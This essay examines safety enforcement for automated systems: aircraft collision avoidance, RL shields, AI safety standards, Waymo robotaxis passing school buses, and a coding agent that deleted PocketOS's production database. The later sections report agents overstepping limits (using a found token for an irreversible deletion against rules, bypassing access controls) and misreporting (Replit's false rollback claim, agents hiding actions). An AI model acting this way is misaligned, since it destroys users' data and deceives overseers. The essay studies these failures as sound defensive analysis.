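The U.S. Air Force said this was the fourth reported save. By 2016 it had installed the software on more than 600 F-16s. In earlier tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, so the total may now be higher. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when pilots fly controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the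 system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

The saves are strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it. The 98% figure is the developer's own estimate, and the system has known gaps. Some are deliberate, such as the conditions in which it stays inactive.

### Shields for learning programs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it normally has to make mistakes to learn what to avoid. Designers can subtract points for each crash, which makes crashes rarer but does not rule them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, introduced a runtime monitor, called a shield, for such programs. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can remove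 unsafe actions before the program chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

A coarse version of the robot shows how the computation works. The robot is $d$ squares from the wall and moves $v$ squares per step. In each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves at the new speed. The computation starts with every state in which the robot has not crashed and deletes those from which every action leads to a crash. With 0 squares left and a speed of 2, for example, braking still moves the robot one square into the wall. The computation then repeatedly deletes states from which every action leads to a crash or to a deleted state. With 2 squares left and a speed of 3, for example, braking leaves the robot with 0 squares and a speed of 2, a state already deleted. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining states are safe, and the shield allows only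 actions that lead to them.

In this example, the shield allows a new speed $v'$ whenever

$$d \ge \frac{v'(v'+1)}{2} ,$$

because the robot covers $v'$ squares now and $v'-1$, $v'-2$ and so on while braking. With 5 squares left and a speed of 2, it may slow to 1 or stay at 2, but a speed of 3 would need 6 squares. The robot can now explore at random for as long as it likes without hitting the wall.

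That holds as long as the model is right. When the robot has 1 square left and a speed of 2, the shield permits only braking. Braking takes the robot to the edge of the wall at a speed of 1, and it stops there in the next step. If the floor is slippery and the speed stays at 2 for one more step, the robot hits the wall even though the shield worked as designed. Adding slippery floors to the model would fix this and make the shield stricter, as a lower $a_{\min}$ did.

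Shields also work for programs that learn without reinforcement. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) put a Simplex monitor around a mobile robot's path-following controller, which had learned by imitating examples. Their system can choose among several backup controllers. For each situation, it works out the states from which a backup can safely bring the robot back, which gives the learned controller more room to act. They report that the system kept the robot safe when they injected faults and successfully shielded the learned controller. The safe regions are based on a model of the robot's behaviour identified at the design stage, so the guarantee holds only as far as the real robot behaves like that model.

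### What standards and law allow

When a fixed monitor surrounds a learned controller, the safety function does not depend on learning. Builders may also want to use learning in the safety function itself, for instance by training a camera system to detect people near a saw and stop the blade.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence in its tables of software techniques, as a method for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 or above without banning it. A builder who uses it anyway is expected to justify the choice. The entry predates modern machine learning, and the standard gives little guidance on showing that a trained network is safe enough.

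ISO/IEC's newer *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) deals with the subject directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Runtime assurance is the second of these uses, and the third resembles the railway project in which a language model drafted rules for checking track data. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

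Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1 in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The guidance will again cover ISO/IEC's three uses.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* on machinery replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the workplace safety agency EU-OSHA. It permits learned components in safety functions but does not let manufacturers approve them on their own. According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess six categories of machinery, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

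The meaning of "self-evolving" matters a good deal because many manufacturers train a network once and then freeze it, so it doesn't change after the sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen models count too, because their behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. That reading would require outside assessment for most machine-learning components in safety functions. Intertek sells such services, and its view is not an official interpretation. Counting only components that keep learning fits the ordinary meaning of the term better, but it would exempt frozen networks that are just as hard to verify.

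On either reading, this requirement would probably not apply to the warehouse robot if a conventional monitor did the braking, because the robot's learned controller would not perform the safety function. If the manufacturer replaced the monitor's distance sensor with a trained camera system, a learned component would perform part of the safety function, and whether an outside body had to assess it would depend on how "self-evolving" is interpreted.

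## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is standing with its signals on. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, broke this rule at least 25 times in Austin between August 2025 and March 2026. The rule should suit robotaxis, because they can obey it by standing still.

If $B$ stands for "a school bus has stopped on this road with its signals on", the rule is

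$$B \rightarrow \text{car stopped}.$$

On an undivided road, drivers in both directions must stop for a stopped school bus. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every American state has such a rule, though the states differ on roads with four lanes or a median.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passed close to the children, and drove away along the bus's other side. A local television station broadcast a video. NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety,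 opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

They had. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded 19 between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. (ISD stands for Independent School District.)

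Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and moved the car to clear the path. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it declared this update a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which required no further work because every car already had the new software.

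On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to the school district that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, reports five violations since then, including one in which a student was still in the road. These five don't prove that the update failed, because they all happened before the rollout was complete, when some cars may still have had the old software.

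That excuse does not cover the later incidents. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a school bus whose red lights had been on for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told FOX Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*). By mid-January the district's total had reached 24 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

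One likely reason is that the cars had more than one fault. Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the fault in the recall report, which leaves at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations unexplained. The recall report describes cars that stop, or begin to, and then drive on, but some of the videos show cars that didn't stop at all, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, makes the same objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He adds that a bus cannot leave until it has closed its door and switched off its signals, so a waiting car has no reason to get out of its way.

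### The recall query of November 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026. It later added a 25 March violation to the inquiry, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the agency's statement that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents or found that the update failed.

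NHTSA's filing marks the total number of Waymo school bus incidents it counted as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny. The agency says most of them came after the software update, so if it counted the 25 known incidents in Austin and Atlanta from before the update, more than 25 must have followed. Published reports from the two cities show only about ten after the update, so the agency may know of many that the public does not.

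Waymo told Reuters that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This may well reflect a real improvement, but a citation comes only after several steps. In Austin, a camera on the bus must record the car, a contractor must pick out the recording, and the police must decide that it shows a violation, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Buses without cameras produce no such citations, and the period since March includes the summer holidays.

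### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The best-documented violation happened in Austin at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear, dry weather and daylight. The preliminary account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. A school bus stood in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with five lanes, picking up students. Its red lights were strobing and both its stop arms were out.
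2. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker, a person whom the cars can ask for advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
6. The remote worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same.

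Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence of events differs from the fault described in the recall report. The car stopped and waited, as the updated software was meant to ensure, and moved only after a person told it that the rule did not apply.

### What a fixed stopping rule would leave unsolved

If Waymo put a monitor like the one described in the previous section around its driving software, the monitor would hold the brakes on whenever a school bus with active signals was ahead, whatever the driving software commanded. This would have prevented the fault described in the recall report, in which the car recognised the bus but gave another aim more weight than the rule.

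On 12 January the same monitor would have released the brakes. It can act only on the system's answer to the question, $\hat B$, so the rule it enforces is

$$\hat B \rightarrow \text{car stopped},$$

and the answer was "No". A fixed rule inherits the errors of whatever recognises its condition, whether that is a learned system or a person.

Let $m$ be the share of stopped buses that the system fails to recognise, and $q$ the share of recognised buses that the car passes anyway. If it passes every bus it fails to recognise, the rate of violations is

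$$m + (1-m)\,q .$$

A perfect monitor reduces $q$ to zero but leaves $m$ unchanged. With invented figures of $m = 0.1\%$ and $q = 1\%$, the rate falls from about 1.1% to 0.1%. If the two figures are swapped, it falls only to 1%.

A lift's door switch detects the door by contact, but a car has to recognize a school bus's signals from a distance, in any light and from any angle. Waymo said its car in Atlanta could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign (Korosec, 2025, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). Only better recognition can fix a case like that. In December 2025 the company collected data on the Austin district's buses, apparently to improve recognition (Texas Tribune, 2026).

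Remote workers can reduce $m$, but their mistakes also count toward it. If cars ask for help in one encounter out of 50, and the worker wrongly answers "No" one time in 100, they will pass one bus in 5,000 for this reason alone. A second worker would catch some of these mistakes, but probably not all, because both would see the same pictures.

Waymo could also make its robotaxis err on the side of stopping. Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its signals show. The system would then need to recognise only the bus, which is larger than its lights and visible from more angles. However, a robotaxi would sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus until somebody released it.

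This approach cannot make the rule fail-safe in the way a track circuit is, because a road has no "clear" signal whose loss would stop the cars. The usual evidence that no school bus is ahead is that the car has not detected one, which could also be the result of a faulty detector. Fitting each bus with a radio beacon wouldn't solve this by itself, because the car would receive no signal whether the beacon was broken or no bus was there.

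### Rules that need only a clock and a map

The district's letter demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This is a substitute rule. It replaces a condition that is hard to recognise with one that is easy to test. If $w$ is true during those hours on a school day and $z$ is true inside the district, the rule is

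$$w \wedge z \rightarrow \text{no driverless car on the road}.$$

A computer can decide this from a clock, a school calendar and a map. Whether the cars can recognise a bus doesn't matter, because buses won't meet any driverless cars during those hours. The company would have to stop accepting trips a little before 5:20 so that the last passengers arrive in time.

The rule would suspend Waymo's service for more than eight hours every school day, including commuting hours. It would prevent many trips that would never have come near a school bus, and a car could still meet one on a school outing at noon. Waymo refused the request.

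Koopman lists narrower options. In engineering terms, he wants Waymo to exclude school buses that are loading from the cars' operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the designers intend them to handle. These are the main ways of doing that without recognising the bus:

| Cars stay away from | Data needed | Buses the rule misses | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole district during bus hours | clock, calendar, boundary | outings and very late buses | over 8 hours per school day |
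| bus routes during bus hours | the routes as well | buses on a diversion | many streets for hours |
| scheduled stops around their times | the timetable as well | buses running late | a few streets for minutes |
| the current position of each bus | live tracking | buses with a broken tracker | least |

Rules that restrict robotaxi service less depend on more data. But live tracking has an advantage over a radio beacon because the district knows how many buses it has sent out. A computer can detect that one is missing from the map and close that bus's whole route to robotaxis until it reappears. Koopman says that Austin ISD appears to have had a tracking app since 2016.

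On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone, after similar incidents in May. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways that month until Waymo showed that it had corrected the problem, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The ban was a substitute for the rule "keep out of construction zones", which a car can obey only if it recognises cones and workers. A car needs only a map to keep off freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them, not only in California.

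### Better than people, or every time

Waymo judges its cars against human drivers. Its chief safety officer wrote in January 2026 that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that he was confident their record around buses was "superior to human drivers", Blad reports. The school district demanded a guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's. If robotaxis pass fewer buses than the drivers they replace, taking them off the road at school times could slightly increase the danger, because many of their passengers would travel in cars driven by people. The district's demand makes the most sense if Waymo's claim is false or if nobody can check it.

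Waymo often cites its crash record, and independent researchers broadly support it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Crash rates don't measure how often the cars illegally pass stopped school buses, because a car can do so many times without hitting anyone.

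Comparisons so far have counted violations per vehicle. School Transportation News calculates that one in four Waymo cars in greater Austin passed a school bus illegally, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles, a rate 65 times as high. But robotaxis drive for much of the day. About 3,000 cars driving a total of two million miles a week average some 34,000 miles a year each, roughly three times as far as an ordinary American car. Adjusting for distance would reduce the ratio to a little over 20. The School Transportation News calculation also assumes just over 100 Waymo cars in Austin. Koopman puts the number at 200, which would halve the ratio again. Waymo's rate would still be higher, but the right comparison is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and nobody has published that figure for either group.

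District police also argue that people learn from a ticket. According to a statement that Koopman quotes, about 98% of the drivers who got one in the first semester did not get a second. "The Waymos were not learning," the assistant police chief told the Texas Tribune. But the 98% is weak evidence of learning, because if one vehicle in 263 gets a ticket and tickets are random, more than 99% of ticketed drivers will avoid a second one without changing their behaviour.

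A robotaxi's behaviour changes only when Waymo changes the software, so a ticket cannot by itself change how the car drives. An update can improve every car at once or, like the August 2025 release, make every car worse.

Koopman proposes a standard between the two. Under it, a robotaxi must be at least as safe as a careful, capable person would be in the same situation. Good driving elsewhere therefore cannot offset violations at school buses, and the car is not compared with careless drivers.

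### How many encounters it takes

Suppose the district agreed to accept a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 instead of a guarantee. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the repetition formula gives a probability of $0.999^n$ that the cars would handle $n$ encounters without a failure. This drops to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995 .$$

About 3,000 encounters without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, because a fleet with a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For any small rate $p$, the number of failure-free encounters needed is about $3/p$.

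If one encounter goes wrong, the calculation has to include the probability of exactly one failure:

$$0.999^n + n\,(0.001)\,0.999^{\,n-1} \le 0.05 ,$$

which requires about 4,700 encounters. Each further failure raises the number again.

| Failures observed | Encounters needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Austin recorded five violations between the completed update and mid-January, so Waymo would have needed about 10,500 encounters there in the same weeks. It almost certainly had far fewer. The only public figure for encounters seems to be "thousands" a week across the country. Waymo's website lists its miles by city, and Austin accounts for 6% of the miles driven without a human driver by the end of 2025. If "thousands" means 5,000 and Austin had 6% of those encounters, Waymo's cars there met about 300 stopped buses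 a week. Excluding the holidays, that makes about 1,650 encounters, or one violation in about 330. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, and Waymo could settle the matter by publishing its count of encounters.

#### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but failures can cluster, as they did when the lift switch stuck in frost. Three thousand encounters on straight roads in daylight are very weak evidence of how the cars will respond to a bus seen from a side street, so the sample has to resemble the encounters they will have later.

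The estimate also depends on noticing every failure. If the cameras catch only half of them, 3,000 encounters with no recorded failure support a failure rate below 1 in 500, not below 1 in 1,000.

For a past record to be evidence of how the cars will behave, the software must also stay the same. According to Waymo's recall report, the features for making way for buses predated the August release but caused no such trouble until that release changed how the cars predict other vehicles' behaviour. The earlier clean record was therefore no evidence about cars running the new release. Koopman raises this objection to Waymo's safety claims in general, since the company drove most of its 100 million miles with earlier versions of the software.

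#### Very low rates

At 5,000 encounters a week, Waymo could record 3,000 of them in less than five days. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean five illegal passes a week, which no school district is likely to accept. One illegal pass in a 36-week school year would be a rate of 1 in 180,000. To support a claim that the rate is below that, Waymo would need 540,000 encounters without a failure, which would take three school years with no changes to the software.

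In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed how quickly such testing becomes impossible. Designers of aircraft systems may aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours. By the rule of $3/p$, confirming that rate takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years for one machine and 340 years for a thousand. Running several separately written programs side by side does not avoid the problem, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which they also cannot test at such low rates.

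Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking how far a clean record supports a prediction. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system beforehand and considers every failure rate equally likely. After $n$ demands without a failure, the probability that the next $n$ will also pass without one is

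$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac12 .$$

A school year without violations would therefore justify only about even odds that the next will also have none. Justifying better odds requires other evidence, such as an analysis of how the system works. Engineers can provide such an analysis for a short program that keeps cars parked between 5:20 and 9:30, but nobody yet knows how to do it for a learned system that has to recognise a school bus.

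## The PocketOS deletion: an instruction where a permission was needed

A computer can recognise a request to delete a database from the name of the command, without the learned system a car needs to recognise a school bus, so a rule against such deletions is easy to enforce. PocketOS, a small software company, relied instead on written instructions to a language model, and in April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using.

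### Two accounts of one request

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. PocketOS founder Jer Crane published his account a day after the deletion as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

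Crane describes the afternoon of Friday 24 April like this:

1. An agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. It met a credential that did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands through a company's programming interface (API). It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
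4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. This took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the customer's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that the API carried out the request immediately, with no way to undo it. The credential problem, the token's original purpose and the rules given to the agent appear only in Crane's account. Only Railway mentions backups stored at another site.

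The two disagree about tokens. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each is "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that the token involved had account scope, the broadest kind, and that narrower ones existed. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and Abdelwahab adds that a project token can cover a single environment. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments and resources. Crane seems to be right about operations, because when a customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* in August 2026, the accepted answer was that Railway had none. Both agree that Railway's token-creation page did not make clear how much each token allowed.

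### Lost for a weekend

The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old, so an early press report in the AI Incident Database described months of data as wiped out. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

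On 27 April Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware reported this in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) and described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data again. The claim of permanent loss was therefore wrong, though reasonable given what Crane could see at the time.

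According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups inside that volume. Railway had documented before the incident that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the request also marked the backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable to the customer. He says Railway separately keeps copies at another site in case of disasters, but not which copy the recovered data came from.

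### Four controls, sorted

| Control | Kind | What happened on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| written rules for the agent | tendency | the agent acted against them |
| token scope | enforcement | Railway checked the token, which allowed the deletion |
| 48-hour undo | enforcement, but only in the dashboard | the request went through the API |
| backups | neither, since they only limit the damage | the ones Crane could see vanished with the data |

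The agent had rules from two places, Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project files. Crane writes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously", but the same model had to follow both sets of rules, so a single fault in the model could defeat both. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had switched these on, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

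One of the rules was narrower than people tend to assume. As the agent later quoted it, the rule forbade destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to databases, but a program that applied it literally would have allowed the request.

The token check worked as Railway had built it, but the token carried far broader permissions than the job required, violating the principle of least privilege. A narrower token might have helped less than it seems, because if the web domains belonged to the production system, a project token for managing them would probably also have allowed deletions there. To allow domain management but not deletion, Railway would have needed tokens limited to specific operations.

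The lack of an undo had already affected another Railway customer. On 13 April, antjanlaban wrote in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that he had used the same command to delete the wrong one of two volumes and had lost his production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions in the dashboard and that the API deleted data permanently. PocketOS's recovery two weeks later suggests that such deletions may not have been permanent. Still, the earlier case shows that the lack of an undo for API deletions was dangerous for people as well as agents, and that at least one employee knew of it.

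### The confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had broken every principle it had been given. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. Crane treats this reply as the agent's testimony and calls it a confession in his title.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes an apology as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. This conversation contained the rules, the command and a question from a man whose data had just been deleted, so an apology listing the broken rules was likely whatever the cause. A different model that had never touched the database could have written much the same apology from the same conversation.

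We can check parts of the agent's answer, such as its claim that nobody had asked for a deletion, against other records. The answer is also fair evidence that the model received the rules, so Cursor probably loaded them. But "I guessed" may be a plausible story made up afterwards, unless the log shows that the agent wrote down this assumption before it sent the request.

Engineers could test how much the rule affected the chance of a deletion. They could restore the situation just before the request, in a copy where deletions do no harm, and run the agent from there several hundred times. They could then repeat the runs after removing the rule, renaming the volume or hiding the token, one change at a time, and compare the number of deletions. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports such an experiment.

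An earlier case gives another reason for caution. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a production database after its user, Jason Lemkin, told it to change nothing. The agent then told him he could not roll the database back, but he found that he could.

### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. If somebody requests a deletion at time $r$, the rule is

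$$\text{data erased at time } t \;\rightarrow\; t \ge r + 48\ \text{hours}.$$

The delay is a substitute for the rule people actually want, which is that nobody deletes a production database by mistake. A computer cannot tell whether a deletion is a mistake, but it can check whether the delay has passed, so the rule has a decidable condition. The delay also doesn't depend on a label such as "staging", so it still works when a label is wrong. It is consistent because it applies equally to an agent, a script and a tired engineer.

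The change also closes the API route around the delay, as complete mediation requires, but other routes may remain. On 7 May a customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), reported in *Production Data Loss* that he had accidentally replaced a volume. The reply offered the 48-hour window if he had deleted the old volume, but apparently not if he had wiped it (emptied it but kept the volume itself). In August Railway's documentation still stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

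In August, Railway's automated support told a customer in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody, including staff, could shorten the delay. If that is right, an agent could not switch it off even with a stolen token, and the delay meets the requirement that the governed system cannot alter the mechanism. Railway has not described what happens if the delay mechanism fails. Presumably the data would stay where it is, because erasing it takes a further step, but that is a guess about the design.

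Abdelwahab reports a second change that delays the deletion of backups too, giving the same protection to the copies a customer would need for a recovery. He also promises to review the page for creating tokens. Clearer wording there would help people choose, but it would not enforce anything.

The delay makes a deletion reversible only if somebody notices it in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. A permission would have blocked the request.

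Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of commands and stores no tokens on the user's disk. He writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. By his own account, the PocketOS agent bypassed the protections Railway had already built by calling the API directly with a token it had found.

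### Strict rules left to a prompt

Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Baracaldo reaches a similar conclusion with a scheme that also covers the rules for which advice is all anyone can give. Besides the scale from hard to soft mechanisms described in the first section, she ranks rules by how precisely somebody has defined them, from strict to fuzzy. In a simplified form, with examples partly from her paper:

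| | Soft mechanism | Hard mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | a prompt asks the agent not to delete the database | access control refuses the deletion |
| Fuzzy rule | a trained classifier looks for hateful speech | none, except for a strict stand-in such as a list of banned words |

The top left cell is "Pretty Please" enforcement, chosen even though a hard mechanism was available. She attributes the Replit deletion to this choice. The choice is tempting because anyone can type any rule into a prompt, and it will then look as though something enforces the rule. In one benchmark she discusses, the prompt contains the rule that a person may book a driving test only if they are at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. Both facts could be stored in a database and checked with a few lines of code.

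PocketOS's rules mixed strict and fuzzy parts. "Never guess" is fuzzy, because nobody knows how to write a predicate for guessing. The rule about git commands is partly strict, because a program can match a particular command, but the program must also decide whether the user "explicitly" asked, which is fuzzy. The rule "this token may only change domains" is entirely strict, and it would protect a database from a token meant for web domains without anyone having to define guessing.

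Training a model to follow instructions better helps, and Baracaldo recommends such models, but she still counts the model and its prompt as a single layer of defence. Crane stresses that he was paying for the best model on the market. A better one would presumably break rules less often, but that doesn't remove the problem. In July, Antipov (2026) reported a similar case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"). Claude Opus 5, a newer model, had confused a production environment with a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

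### What a prompt does to an agent's actions

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains the difference more exactly. It treats each run of an agent as a path, a sequence of steps that the model chooses as it goes. The same task can lead to many paths, some more probable than others. A prompt shifts these probabilities, usually towards better paths, but every path remains possible. Access control removes all paths that contain a forbidden step.

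To put this in numbers, let $a$ be the probability that the agent requests a disastrous deletion during one task, and $g$ the probability that the system carries out such a request. The chance of losing the database is then

$$a \times g .$$

An instruction lowers $a$, and a permission that excludes deletion brings $g$ to zero. On 24 April $g$ was 1. Suppose that good instructions had brought $a$ down to 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure) and that a company's agents do 50 independent tasks on each of 250 working days. Over the year, the probability of at least one such deletion is

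$$1 - 0.9999^{12{,}500} \approx 71\% .$$

The value of $a$ also changes with the situation. Baracaldo cites *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which tested how agents respond to harmless errors such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs with a simulated error, the agents did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls, and in over half of these cases they never told the user. The mismatched credential at PocketOS was this kind of error. An agent's good record when everything works may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave when a password fails.

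Kaptein and colleagues want a policy engine, a program outside the agent, to check each proposed step before it runs. The engine takes as input the agent's identity, its actions so far, the proposed step, and relevant facts about other agents. It then computes the probability of a violation, and the same inputs always produce the same result. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and it would have been enough to protect PocketOS.

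But companies do sometimes need to delete volumes. One of the policies in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* blocks a high-risk agent's external actions until a person's approval appears in the path. For deletions, it would read

$$\text{next step deletes a volume} \;\wedge\; \text{no approval in the path} \;\rightarrow\; \text{refuse}.$$

The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use. Crane complains that Railway didn't ask anyone to type "DELETE", but an agent can type "DELETE" too, so he proposes confirmation by text message or email. An agent that reads its user's email could complete the email confirmation itself. Kaptein and colleagues add that approvals stop helping when people receive too many requests and approve them all without checking.

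They also separate voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without it. The PocketOS agent used `curl`, a general program for sending requests over the internet. An engine that watched only special tools for managing Railway would have missed the request, but a check in Railway's API would have caught it whatever program sent it. Even enforced compliance assumes that the agent stays inside the environment the engine controls, which they regard as an open problem for agents that can write and run their own code. They offer a framework and report no experiments.

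### Rules that only a tendency can serve

Not every rule worth having should become a permission. Baracaldo's example of a chatbot that must not flatter its users shows why. Researchers still disagree about what counts as flattery. A ban on phrases such as "great idea" would block honest praise and miss flattery that is worded differently. A ban on all praise would be easy to enforce, but it would stop the chatbot from telling a student that a correct proof is correct.

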